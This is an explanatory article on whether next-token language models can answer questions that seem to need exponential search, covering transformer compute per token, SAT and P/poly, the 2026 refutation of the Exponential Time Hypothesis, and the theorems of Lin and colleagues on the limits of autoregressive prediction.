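# Can Next-Token Language Models Answer Questions That Seem to Require Exponential Search?

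## The question, and how a language model spends computation

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its designers fix how much arithmetic it does for each token, so a hard question gets no more arithmetic per token than an easy one. Some questions seem to require a search through a set of possible answers that doubles in size with each added variable. Finding out whether a language model can still answer such questions, and how much computation that takes, requires both experiments and complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they take.

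The standard example is a logical formula such as this one:

(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)

Each of the four variables can be true or false, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 assignments. The formula is true when both bracketed clauses are true. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether any assignment makes a formula true. (In the version called 3-SAT, every clause has three literals, each of which is a variable or its negation.) *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula and gives 1101 as a solution, meaning that A1, A2 and A4 are true and A3 is false. One reading of the formula is enough to check this, because A1 is true and appears in both clauses, which makes both true.

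Finding a solution looks much harder than checking one, because each added variable doubles the number of possible assignments. Twenty variables give about a million assignments, and a hundred give about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer testing a billion assignments per second would need about 40 trillion years to test all the assignments for a hundred variables, while the time to check one assignment grows only with the length of the formula. The small formula above takes less work than its 16 possible assignments suggest, though, because 11 of them satisfy it and anyone who notices that A1 satisfies both clauses can stop there.

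### Houses, drinks and hidden rules

Puzzles written in ordinary language can have the same gap between finding an answer and checking it. In a zebra puzzle, each house in a row has one occupant, and the solver must work out who lives where, who drinks what, and so on. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three houses, three names, three drinks and three hobbies. Arnold does not live in the first house, and neither does the photographer. Eric drinks milk and Arnold drinks water. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, who does not live in the second house.

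Three names can go into three houses in 3! = 6 ways, and so can the drinks and the hobbies, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 candidate grids. In general, N houses with M attributes give (N!)^M grids. People solve the small puzzle by reasoning from the clues rather than checking all 216 grids. The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left and so cannot be in house 1, and the last clue rules out house 2, so Eric is in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. Arnold must then be in house 2 with his water, which leaves Peter, the tea and the gardening for house 1 and photography for Eric. With larger grids, the solver often has to guess, run into a contradiction and go back. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) built puzzles with up to eight houses and ten attributes, and the largest size has about 10^46 candidate grids.

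Sometimes the candidates are hypotheses. In a task that psychologists first gave to children, a machine switches on when certain objects, called "blickets", are on it, and the player has to discover the rule by trying things out. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a version with five objects, in which the rule is either that all the blickets must be present together or that any one of them is enough. Five objects have 31 non-empty subsets, so two rules for each subset give 62 hypotheses. Only 57 are distinct, because the two rules are the same when there is only one blicket. With ten objects, there are 2,036 distinct hypotheses.

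Suppose that neither A alone nor B alone switches the machine on. That leaves 33 of the 57 hypotheses. If A and B together then switch it on, the only hypothesis left is that A and B are the blickets and the machine needs both. Three well-chosen tests are therefore enough to rule out the other 56. Checking a hypothesis is again quick, since one only has to compare it with each recorded observation, but here a hypothesis that passes can still be wrong, as all 33 fitted the first two observations. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) enlarges the task to as many as eight objects and adds an exclusive-or rule. It also uses Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which the player proposes triples of numbers to find a hidden rule about them, and the number of possible rules has no obvious limit.

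### How a model produces one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this design formally. A transformer first turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

The first step is attention, which moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each position receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In a model that generates text, a position can use only its own value and those of earlier positions. The second step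 is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. This run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The model then appends the chosen token to the input and runs again, which makes it autoregressive. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) describes this loop as continuing until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches the maximum length.

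How much arithmetic does a token cost? A parameter is one of the learned numbers in the network's matrices, and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A network with N parameters therefore spends about 2N operations on a token. This is the forward-pass part of a rule of thumb that How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives matrix by matrix. (Training costs about 6N, because the network also has to compute how each parameter should change.)

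Here N is the number of active parameters. Many large models split part of each layer into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, so processing a token takes about 208 billion operations. A few recent designs also run some of their layers more than once. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* reports that GLM-5.4, from November 2026, has 78 distinct layers and runs 28 of them twice, for 106 layer applications per token. In such models, N must count a parameter each time the network uses it. The table's first row comes from the model card and the others from Raschka's gallery. The last column is twice the third.

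| Model | Parameters stored | Parameter uses per token | Layers applied per token | Rough operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | 208 billion |
| Tencent Hy4 | 770 billion | 49 billion | 78 | 98 billion |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 5.4 billion | 48 | 11 billion |
| Liquid AI's dense model | 1.73 billion | 1.73 billion | 24 | 3.5 billion |

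The rule leaves out the computation used to compare queries with keys, which grows with the length of the text. According to How To Scale Your Model, in a standard transformer whose vectors have about 8,000 entries, this computation equals all the rest at about 64,000 tokens. Newer kinds of attention reduce it. DeepSeek (2026) estimates that with a million tokens of context, its V4-Pro model needs 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor needed, although it has more active parameters. So the computation per token depends on the architecture and on how much text precedes the token, not on whether the question is hard.

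### Written tokens as memory

A model can vary its total computation by changing the number of tokens it writes. Before answering, it can write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, which later forward passes take as input.

The only information a language model passes from one step of computation to the next is the text and what can be computed from it. In an example from the Kimi K3 card, a user asks for three random numbers, and the model lists five in its reasoning text, then gives the user the first three. When the user next asks for the other two numbers it had in mind, the model can supply them only if the software has passed the earlier reasoning text back in. Serving software does store key and value vectors from earlier positions to save time, but the network could recompute them entirely from the tokens already there.

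Writing tokens also lets a model carry out a longer chain of dependent steps than it has layers. A vector computed in layer 40 can influence later positions only from layer 41 upward, so within a single pass the chain can't be longer than the number of layers. A token the model has written enters again at the first layer, so the chain can continue. For example, a model working on the formula above could write that it is trying A1 as false and that A4 must then be false too, and continue from there as a person would on paper.

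Even if testing one assignment took a single operation, the 208 billion operations that Kimi K3 performs per token would cover every assignment of only 37 variables. By the 2N rule, its full context of 1,048,576 tokens would cover 57 variables, only 20 more. A model that handles larger instances must be doing something other than testing every assignment.

### P, NP and P/poly

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the length n of the input. A problem is in P if one algorithm answers every instance in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. Checking whether a given assignment satisfies a given formula is a problem in P.

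NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. SAT is the usual example, with the satisfying assignment as the proof. A "no" may have no such short proof, because showing that a formula has no solution means excluding every assignment somehow. SAT is also NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues point out that zebra puzzles on grids of unlimited size are NP-complete too, even if every clue either places something in a particular house or rules out a pairing. Most researchers expect P and NP to differ, but nobody has proved it.

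A trained network does not quite fit the definition of P, because its parameters may have taken months of computation to find. The class P/poly allows for this by giving the algorithm an advice string, whose length is polynomial in the input length n and whose content depends only on n. The advice can be arbitrarily hard to compute. One example is the problem of deciding whether program n in a numbered list of all computer programs ever halts, where n is written as a row of n strokes. No algorithm can solve this for every n, but one bit of advice for each length gives the answer, so the problem is in P/poly. Lin, Jaech and colleagues treat trained parameters as the advice, which lets them ask what a model could do after unlimited training. However, the same advice string has to serve every input of length n. The halting example has only one such input, whereas SAT has exponentially many,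 so a string of polynomial length is too short to hold a separate answer for each.

All three definitions concern the worst case, so an algorithm counts as fast only if it is fast on the hardest instance of each length. A SAT solver that took exponential time on just one formula of each length, and finished quickly on all the others, would still be an exponential-time solver. Average-case statements concern instances from a stated source, such as the program that generates the ZebraLogic puzzles. The program fills in a grid at random, writes down clues that are true of it, and discards clues for as long as the solution stays unique. The puzzles differ in difficulty as well as in size. To measure difficulty, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues ran Z3, a standard solver, 32 times on each puzzle and averaged the number of times it hit a contradiction and had to back up. For some puzzles the average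 is zero, and straightforward deduction is typically enough to solve them. A model's score on this kind of benchmark measures average-case performance, and it can be high even if the model can't solve the hardest instances.

### The exact question

A language model can use three resources to answer a question. The first is network size, the number of parameters the model stores, which limits how much it can keep of what training worked out beforehand. The second is computation per token, the arithmetic in one forward pass at one position. Designers can arrange this arithmetic in width (many operations side by side in a layer) or in depth (many layers one after another). The third is the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. Each resource can change without the others changing by the same factor. For example, Kimi K3 stores about 27 times as many parameters as it uses on any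 one token, and a user who asks for more reasoning gets more tokens from the same network.

"Can a language model solve SAT?" is too vague to answer. We first need to specify whether we mean all formulas or only those from a particular source, and whether the model must determine whether a solution exists or write one out.

Input length also matters. A small table is enough to solve a four-variable formula, and any real model has a maximum input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the idealisation that theorists use, in which inputs grow without limit and the number of intermediate tokens is a function f(n) of the input length. Theorems of this kind describe growth with input length and do not by themselves establish whether a particular network can handle 50 variables.

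Reliability also matters, and what a given percentage means depends on the task. Guessing gets half the answers right on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, but only 1 in 216 on the puzzle with three houses. An error rate of one in a hundred may be excellent for a scheduling assistant, but a system with that error rate does not solve SAT under the definitions above, which allow no errors.

Finally, the model may have to answer immediately, or it may be able to write intermediate tokens first. If it has to answer immediately, all the work must fit into the layers of a single pass. If it can write intermediate tokens, it matters how many it needs and whether that number grows exponentially with input length. The full question is therefore how large a network, how much computation per token and how many tokens a correct answer requires, for a given class of problems, input length and tolerable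 error rate.

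## When a question really needs exponential search

The number of candidates is a poor guide to how long it takes to find the right one. In the hidden-parity problem, for example, some of n switches control a lamp, which is on exactly when an odd number of those switches are up. A player has to work out which switches matter by repeatedly setting the switches and looking at the lamp. Any subset of the switches could be the answer, so there are 2^n candidates.

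Take three switches, and let s1 be 1 if switch 1 matters and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for s2 and s3. If the lamp is on when switches 1 and 2 are up, then s1 + s2 is odd. Counting modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0, three observations might give these equations:

s1 + s2 = 1; s2 + s3 = 1; s1 + s2 + s3 = 0

Adding the first equation to the third cancels s1 and s2 and leaves s3 = 1. The second equation then gives s2 = 0, and the first gives s1 = 1. The player has found, without testing any hypothesis, that switches 1 and 3 control the lamp.

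The general method is Gaussian elimination. For each unknown, the solver picks an equation that contains it and adds that equation to every other one that contains it, which leaves the unknown in only one equation. This takes about n^3 steps, because each of the n unknowns requires updating about n equations with n coefficients each. A hundred switches need about a million steps, although there are 1.3 × 10^30 hypotheses. If the player sets the switches at random, n + 10 observations are enough more than 99.9% of the time. Each equation that doesn't follow from the earlier ones rules out half of the remaining hypotheses. At most n equations describe all the hypotheses that are left, so the solver never has to list them.

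### What noise does to the shortcut

Suppose the lamp shows the wrong state 10% of the time, at random. Elimination works by adding equations, and a sum is correct only if an even number of the equations in it are wrong. A sum of k equations is therefore correct with probability 1/2 + (1/2) × 0.8^k, which is 90% for a single equation, 55% for ten and 50.0007% for fifty. With a hundred switches, most of the equations that elimination produces are correct only about half the time.

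One way around this is for the player to pick n observations, hope they are all correct, and solve them. The player then tests the result on the other observations, where the true answer agrees with about 90% and a wrong one with about half. With a hundred switches, about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds, which a computer can handle easily, but with a thousand switches only about one in 6 × 10^45 does.

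This version of the problem is called learning parity with noise, or noisy parity. A few times n observations are still enough for an exhaustive search to identify the answer, but the noise makes the fast method fail. In 2000, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published a method that takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, where O( ) hides a constant factor. This is faster than exhaustive search but still far from polynomial.

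### Two more shortcuts, and a long answer

SAT becomes easy if every clause of a formula has only two literals. Gasarch notes in *Good but still Exp Algorithms for 3-SAT* that this case, 2-SAT, is in P. The clause "A or B" means that if either literal is false, the other must be true. A solver can set A to true and follow all the consequences. If it finds no contradiction, it can keep these assignments for good, because every clause containing an assigned variable is now true. If it finds one, A must be false, and if that also leads to a contradiction, the formula has no solution. In 3-SAT, setting A to false in "A or B or C" leaves "B or C", and the solver may have to guess.

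The shortest route between two towns can also be found without checking every route. If 31 towns lie in a row with two roads between each pair of neighbours, there are 2^30 routes from one end to the other, about a billion. You can find the shortest with 30 comparisons, one for each gap, because the choice in one gap doesn't affect the others. On a general map with n towns, a standard algorithm finds the shortest routes between all pairs in about n^3 steps by storing only the best distance found so far for each pair.

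Other questions take exponentially long because the answer itself is exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to go back on top of it. Each added disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves for n discs. But the player never has to search, because the smallest disc moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between only one legal move doesn't involve it.

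Solving the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs takes 1,048,575 moves, so even at one token per move, the full list would fill all but one token of Kimi K3's context. But it is easy to work out which disc moves on a given turn by counting how many times the turn number can be halved before it is odd. For turn 500,000 the count is five, so the sixth-smallest disc moves. A language model's failure to write out the whole list is evidence about its ability to produce long, accurate output, not about its ability to search.

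### Backtracking and random formulas

Nobody knows a shortcut for 3-SAT as good as elimination or the 2-SAT method. Practical solvers therefore guess, but they skip most of the assignments. Gasarch describes the classic procedure, DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. When only one literal of a clause is left, the solver makes it true. When a variable appears only with negation or only without, the solver gives it the value that satisfies all its clauses. Otherwise it guesses a value for some variable, and if a clause later becomes false, it backtracks to the last guess and tries the other value. A contradiction that appears after 20 of 100 variables have values rules out 2^80 assignments. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction as a new clause, so they don't repeat it elsewhere in the search.

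Theorists have also proved worst-case guarantees. A clause with three literals forbids one of the eight settings of its variables, and trying only the other seven reduces the bound from 2^n to about 1.91^n. The best deterministic bound that *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) uses for comparison is 2^(0.4092n), or about 1.33^n. For a hundred variables, this lowers the bound from about 10^30 to about 2 trillion, but the bound is still exponential and doubles with every two or three additional variables.

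One way to study how hard a typical formula is is to draw m clauses at random over n variables and vary the ratio m/n. With few clauses per variable, nearly every formula has a solution, and with many, almost none does. As n grows, the change becomes more abrupt and settles near 4.27 clauses per variable. This is called a phase transition, by analogy with freezing. Each clause excludes one assignment in eight, so the average number of solutions is 2^n × (7/8)^m. For a hundred variables, that average is still about 200,000 at the transition, even though about half the formulas have no solution, because a few have enormous numbers of them. The average therefore can't be used to locate the transition.

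The hardest random formulas are near the transition. K-Dense (2026) ran a solver on formulas with 50 and 100 variables. Half the formulas had a solution at 4.37 clauses per variable for the smaller size and 4.27 for the larger. Median solving time peaked at a ratio of 4.4 for both sizes, reaching 12.7 milliseconds with 50 variables and 254 milliseconds with 100. Doubling the number of variables multiplied the number of assignments by about 10^15 and the peak time by 20. Two small sizes can't establish a growth rate, but these times show that the solver visits very little of the search space.

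Well below the transition, there are so many solutions that a solver rarely loses much time to a wrong guess. Well above it, a few guesses usually produce a contradiction, so each branch of the search is short. Near it, a solver can assign many variables before an early wrong guess leads to a contradiction. Formulas that engineers generate to check chips and software can be much larger yet easier to solve, with 10,000 variables rather than 300, for example, because a few variables determine most of the others.

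### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

For 27 years, researchers commonly assumed that the hardest 3-SAT formulas would always take exponential time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed this in 1999 as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. An improvement from 1.33^n to 1.1^n would have been compatible with ETH. The strong version, SETH, is about k-SAT, in which clauses have up to k literals. It says that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. This means that when clauses are long enough, no algorithm is much faster than trying every assignment. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes SETH.

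That refutation came in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed k, the new algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), times a polynomial in the size of the formula. ETH fails because the exponent divided by n tends to zero, so it eventually falls below any constant c. This ratio falls very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it is 0.66 for 2^100 variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000.

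Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the proof checker Lean 4 has verified a version of the proof. An internal OpenAI model independently found a similar proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced it on October 26, calling the manuscript "a form of raw research data" for outside experts to study. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with an elementary proof of 18 pages.

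The discovery is itself an example of search. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is a problem in NP, because a checker can verify a proposed proof quickly. Even for a short proof, there are far more than 14 million candidates, and the model evidently didn't try them one by one. We can't infer from this one instance how long the hardest statements would take.

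The algorithm counts the assignments that satisfy a formula without trying assignments one by one. The formula has a solution if the count is above zero. In Majdoddin's account of the Anthropic version, the algorithm divides the clauses into clusters and gives each cluster its own copies of the variables it needs. A combination of settings is included in the count if every cluster's clauses are true and all copies of each variable have the same value. Counting these combinations directly would take exponential time. The algorithm instead arranges the clusters in a grid and replaces the tests for matching values with an exactly equal sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs. For each term, it can merge either the rows or the columns of the grid with little computation. This leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, so it can repeat the step.

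The square root in the bound comes from this repetition. Each extra level squares the number of clusters, K, that the method needs, which doubles log K, and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. The exponent therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K).

According to the Anthropic paper, the algorithm beats trying all assignments only when the logarithm of the number of clauses exceeds 8,000. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, a number whose base-2 logarithm is only 266. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when that algorithm stops being an exhaustive search, and got even larger numbers. Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier ones and then tightened it.

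| Algorithm | Formulas | Compared with | Smallest size at which it could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | One clause per variable | Trying all assignments | About 2^8,000 clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | One clause per variable | Best earlier algorithms | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes | One clause per variable | Best earlier algorithms | About 2^420 clauses |
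| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes | Any 3-SAT formula | Best earlier algorithms | About 2^(8.6 billion) variables (estimate) |
| OpenAI's faster version | Any k-SAT formula | Trying all assignments | 2^131,071 variables and clauses |

Further tightening won't make the method practical. In Majdoddin's model of the running time, no algorithm of the same grid type can offer a speedup on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. The refutation therefore changes what theorists can assume about how running time grows as formulas get arbitrarily large, but it doesn't make any formula that fits in a computer easier to solve.

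### What replaces it, and which problems gain

The new bound is only just below exponential, so it doesn't refute a slightly weaker hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above 0. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute it, but the new algorithms take longer than that when n is large. If the hypothesis holds, problems such as 3-colouring a graph still need nearly exponential time, with exponents only slightly smaller than those in the old lower bounds.

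Many other NP problems gain nothing. Fortnow's examples are Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, and Travelling Salesman, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities. Their best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps. Both problems translate into 3-SAT, but the translation adds too many variables. For example, the natural way to describe a tour uses one variable for each pairing of a city with a position, n^2 in all, and a bound only slightly below 2^(n^2) is much worse than 2^n.

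Even n log n variables are too many for the new algorithm to help, because it saves less than a factor of log n in the exponent. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives this as the obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected set of nodes in a graph. Some of these problems do gain if the solution doesn't have to be connected. For example, Independent Set, which asks for a large group of nodes with no edges between them, now has a subexponential algorithm.

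### The quadratic cost of attention

Theorists also use SETH to argue that algorithms for some problems already solvable in polynomial time can't be made much faster. One such problem is computing attention in transformers, which compares every query with every key and so needs about n^2 comparisons for n tokens. Several results show that, if SETH holds, no algorithm can compute attention accurately in n^(2−ε) time when the scores can be large.

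The argument starts by splitting the v variables of a formula into two halves, each with 2^(v/2) possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula if no clause has a 1 in both vectors, meaning the vectors are orthogonal. So a method that finds an orthogonal pair among N = 2^(v/2) vectors in N^(2−ε) steps would solve SAT in about 2^((1−ε/2)v) steps, which SETH rules out.

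Attention can do this comparison because, when scores are large, softmax puts almost all the weight on the key with the largest dot product. After a change of sign, that key is the orthogonal vector, if there is one. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) describes a recent hardness result of this type, which Gupta and colleagues derived from the problem of finding the largest inner product.

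These results have lost the support of SETH, but nobody has found a way to turn the SAT algorithms into faster attention. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors implies a fast one for SAT, but not the reverse. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that the conjecture about orthogonal vectors is still open and the best algorithm for them is only slightly faster than comparing all pairs. A lower bound for attention can therefore rest directly on that conjecture. SAT also still provides some support. Brunner and colleagues note that the new algorithms don't refute the hypothesis that formulas with clauses of unlimited length need about 2^n steps, and the construction with two halves works for those formulas too if the vectors can be long. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) tries to restore lower bounds for problems such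 as edit distance in a similar way, using a hypothesis about formulas whose clause length grows with log n.

The quadratic bound is about the compute needed to process a long text, so it doesn't show that transformers can't solve search problems.

### What still stands in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would need an exponent of a constant times log n, and the new exponent is almost n. William Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), gives a reason to trust P ≠ NP more than the conjectures refuted in October. These included the conjecture that no algorithm can find three numbers that sum to zero among n integers in much less than n^2 steps, and a similar one about shortest paths. An algorithm from Anthropic refuted the first by taking n^1.9992 steps, and the exponent for shortest paths is now 2.9995. Only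 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to each of these, whereas a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Gasarch acknowledges that this doesn't prove P ≠ NP.

P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. The assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly is stronger than P ≠ NP, because it also rules out polynomial-time algorithms that use an advice string. Neither assumption has been proved, and a proof of the stronger one looks remote. Chukhin notes that nobody has shown that any problem in NP needs circuits of more than linear size.

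Factoring large integers is in NP, since multiplying the factors checks the answer, but few researchers think it is NP-complete. ETH does not imply that factoring takes exponential time, and the number field sieve already factors an n-bit number in roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is far below 2^(cn). In late November, rumours spread that an AI had broken RSA, the encryption method that relies on factoring. On December 1, Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that this was false. The papers behind the rumours were about lattice-based encryption, and the new attack in one of them requires a quantum computer and an impossible number of operations. By that date, nobody had published a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers.

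The refutation of ETH doesn't yield a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parity either. A typical observation involves half of the n unknowns, and writing it as three-literal clauses takes about n/2 extra variables. With 2n observations, that makes about n^2 variables, too many for the new algorithm to help. The nearest published attack is on learning with errors, a relative of noisy parity that uses larger numbers instead of bits. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, had ChatGPT work out how to apply the SAT method to versions with extra structure. The attack takes subexponential time when the errors are small enough, but the sizes at which it would start to help are again astronomical.

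## The argument that next-token prediction cannot do it

Suppose a language model with polynomially many parameters, doing polynomial work per token, could write a satisfying assignment immediately after any formula that has one. A program could then solve SAT by running the model and checking its output, with the parameters as the advice string, so SAT would be in P/poly. If P/poly does not contain NP, as is usually assumed, no such model exists.

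Lin and colleagues prove in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that such a model can't match the probabilities of a text that lists formulas with their solutions, although a simple program can check every line.

### Formulas followed by their solutions

Each string in this text encodes a formula in zeros and ones, then gives an assignment that satisfies it, with one digit per variable. For example, after the formula (A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4), 1101 is a valid ending but 0001 is not. A valid string of n digits gets weight (1/3)^(n+1), and every other string gets zero. Since there are 2^n strings of n digits, the weights add up to at most 1, and dividing each weight by the total turns them into probabilities.

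Computing the weight of a complete string is easy. Lin and colleagues describe a small recurrent network that does it for 3-SAT, reading one symbol at a time and keeping a running memory. The network has one unit for each possible clause. A unit switches on when its clause appears in the formula, and off when the assignment makes one of the clause's literals true. If any unit is still on at the end, the weight is zero.

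A next-token model must produce the same probabilities one symbol at a time. All solutions of a formula have the same length and therefore the same weight, so the probability that a 1 follows the formula is the share of its solutions that begin with 1. In the example, A1 is true in eight of the 11 solutions, so the right prediction is 8/11. For a formula with a hundred variables, finding this share means knowing how the solutions divide between the 2^99 assignments where A1 is true and the 2^99 where it is false.

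To turn this into a test for satisfiability, Lin and colleagues have to deal with formulas that have no solution. No string begins with such a formula, so the probability of the next symbol is undefined. They get around this by adding a variable, here called B, whose value comes before the others:

(not B and not A1 and not A2 and not A3 and not A4) or (B and the original formula)

Setting everything to false satisfies the new formula. In every other solution, B is true and the remaining variables solve the original. If the original has s solutions, the new formula has s + 1, and a 1 comes first with probability s/(s + 1), which is 11/12 in the example and exactly zero when the original has no solution. Building the new formula takes very little time, so anyone who could compute this probability could decide SAT.

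This proves Theorem 1, which states that if P/poly does not contain NP, no next-token model with polynomially many parameters and polynomial work per token has exactly the right probabilities for this text. The proof doesn't depend on where the parameters came from, so more data or longer training can't help. The theorem also holds when a user supplies the formula and the model only has to continue it, because the proof uses only the prediction right after the formula.

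### Zeros, rankings and rough estimates

Theorem 2 weakens the requirement from exact probabilities to positive probability for valid strings and zero for all others. Even this is too much to require, because we can test satisfiability by checking only whether the probability of a 1 is above zero.

A simpler reason real models can't meet this requirement is that their softmax output gives every token a positive probability. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that fine-tuning can therefore never remove an unwanted string completely. They also prove a version of Theorem 1 for a model whose output has to pass a filter. Their version needs only the weaker assumption that P and NP differ, because they consider one fixed model rather than new parameters for each input length.

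A model that is wrong about which strings should get zero probability might still be useful if it ranked valid strings above invalid ones. Under Theorem 3, any next-token model that gives every valid string a positive probability gets some of these comparisons wrong. Suppose it gives some invalid string a probability of 2^−50. A formula with 50 variables that is true under every assignment, such as (A1 or not A1) and (A2 or not A2) and so on, has 2^50 solutions. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them gets 2^−50 or less. The model therefore ranks a valid string no higher than the invalid one.

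This failure matters less than it may seem to, because the two strings contain different formulas. Someone who uses a model to choose between answers compares answers to the same question, and a next-token model can get all of those comparisons right. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) describes such a model. It writes an assignment, choosing each variable's value with a fair coin flip, and then checks whether the assignment satisfies the formula. If it does, the text ends. Otherwise the model adds one of two extra symbols at random before ending. With m variables, each text with a correct assignment has probability 2^−m, and each text with an incorrect one has half that probability. Pachet and Roy build the formula into the model, but the model could read it from the prompt instead.

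Lin and colleagues write that scores from a next-token model can't be used to verify a solution. Pachet and Roy's construction shows that this claim is too strong if the model may mark a wrong assignment after writing it. The hard part is to avoid writing a wrong assignment. Pachet and Roy also use the construction to prove that finding a model's most probable complete text is NP-hard, because in their construction the most probable text contains a solution whenever one exists.

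Theorem 4 covers rough estimates, such as probabilities that only have to be within a factor of ten of the truth. Lin and colleagues add seven spare variables to the modified formula. These variables must all be false when B is false and can take any values when B is true, so each solution of the original formula now counts 2^7 = 128 times. If the original has no solution, B is certain to be false. If it has at least one, the probability that B is false is at most 1/129. An estimate within a factor of ten would be at least 0.1 in the first case and at most 0.08 in the second, so it would still decide SAT. An estimate within 0.4 of the true value would too. The theorem holds even if every string has a positive probability, as with softmax, and the model may use random numbers and miss the required accuracy up to a third of the time.

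These four theorems rest on an unproved assumption, but Lin and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need one. In this version, the text consists of programs, each followed by a complete record of its run until it halts. A reader can check each record step by step. However, a program can appear in the text only if it halts, and no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they halt. A next-token model with one fixed set of parameters therefore can't match the text, however long it computes. Lin and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that parameters that grow polynomially with the length of the text wouldn't help either.

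### A product and its factors

The order of the text makes these predictions hard, and factoring gives a simpler example. An ordinary program can print two random primes and their product in either order. To print [p, q, pq], it picks two primes, say 61 and 53, multiplies them and prints [61, 53, 3233]. It can print [pq, p, q] just as easily, as [3233, 61, 53], because both primes are still in its memory.

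A next-token model can handle the first order. It writes the two primes, then reads them from its own text and multiplies them to get the product. In the second order it has to write the product first, so when it gets to the first factor the text contains only 3233. The vectors that the network computed at earlier positions don't help, because they depend only on that same text. So the model has to compute 61 from 3233, just as it would if somebody else had typed the number. If it could do this for large numbers, anyone could factor one by typing a bracket, the number and a comma, and letting the model continue.

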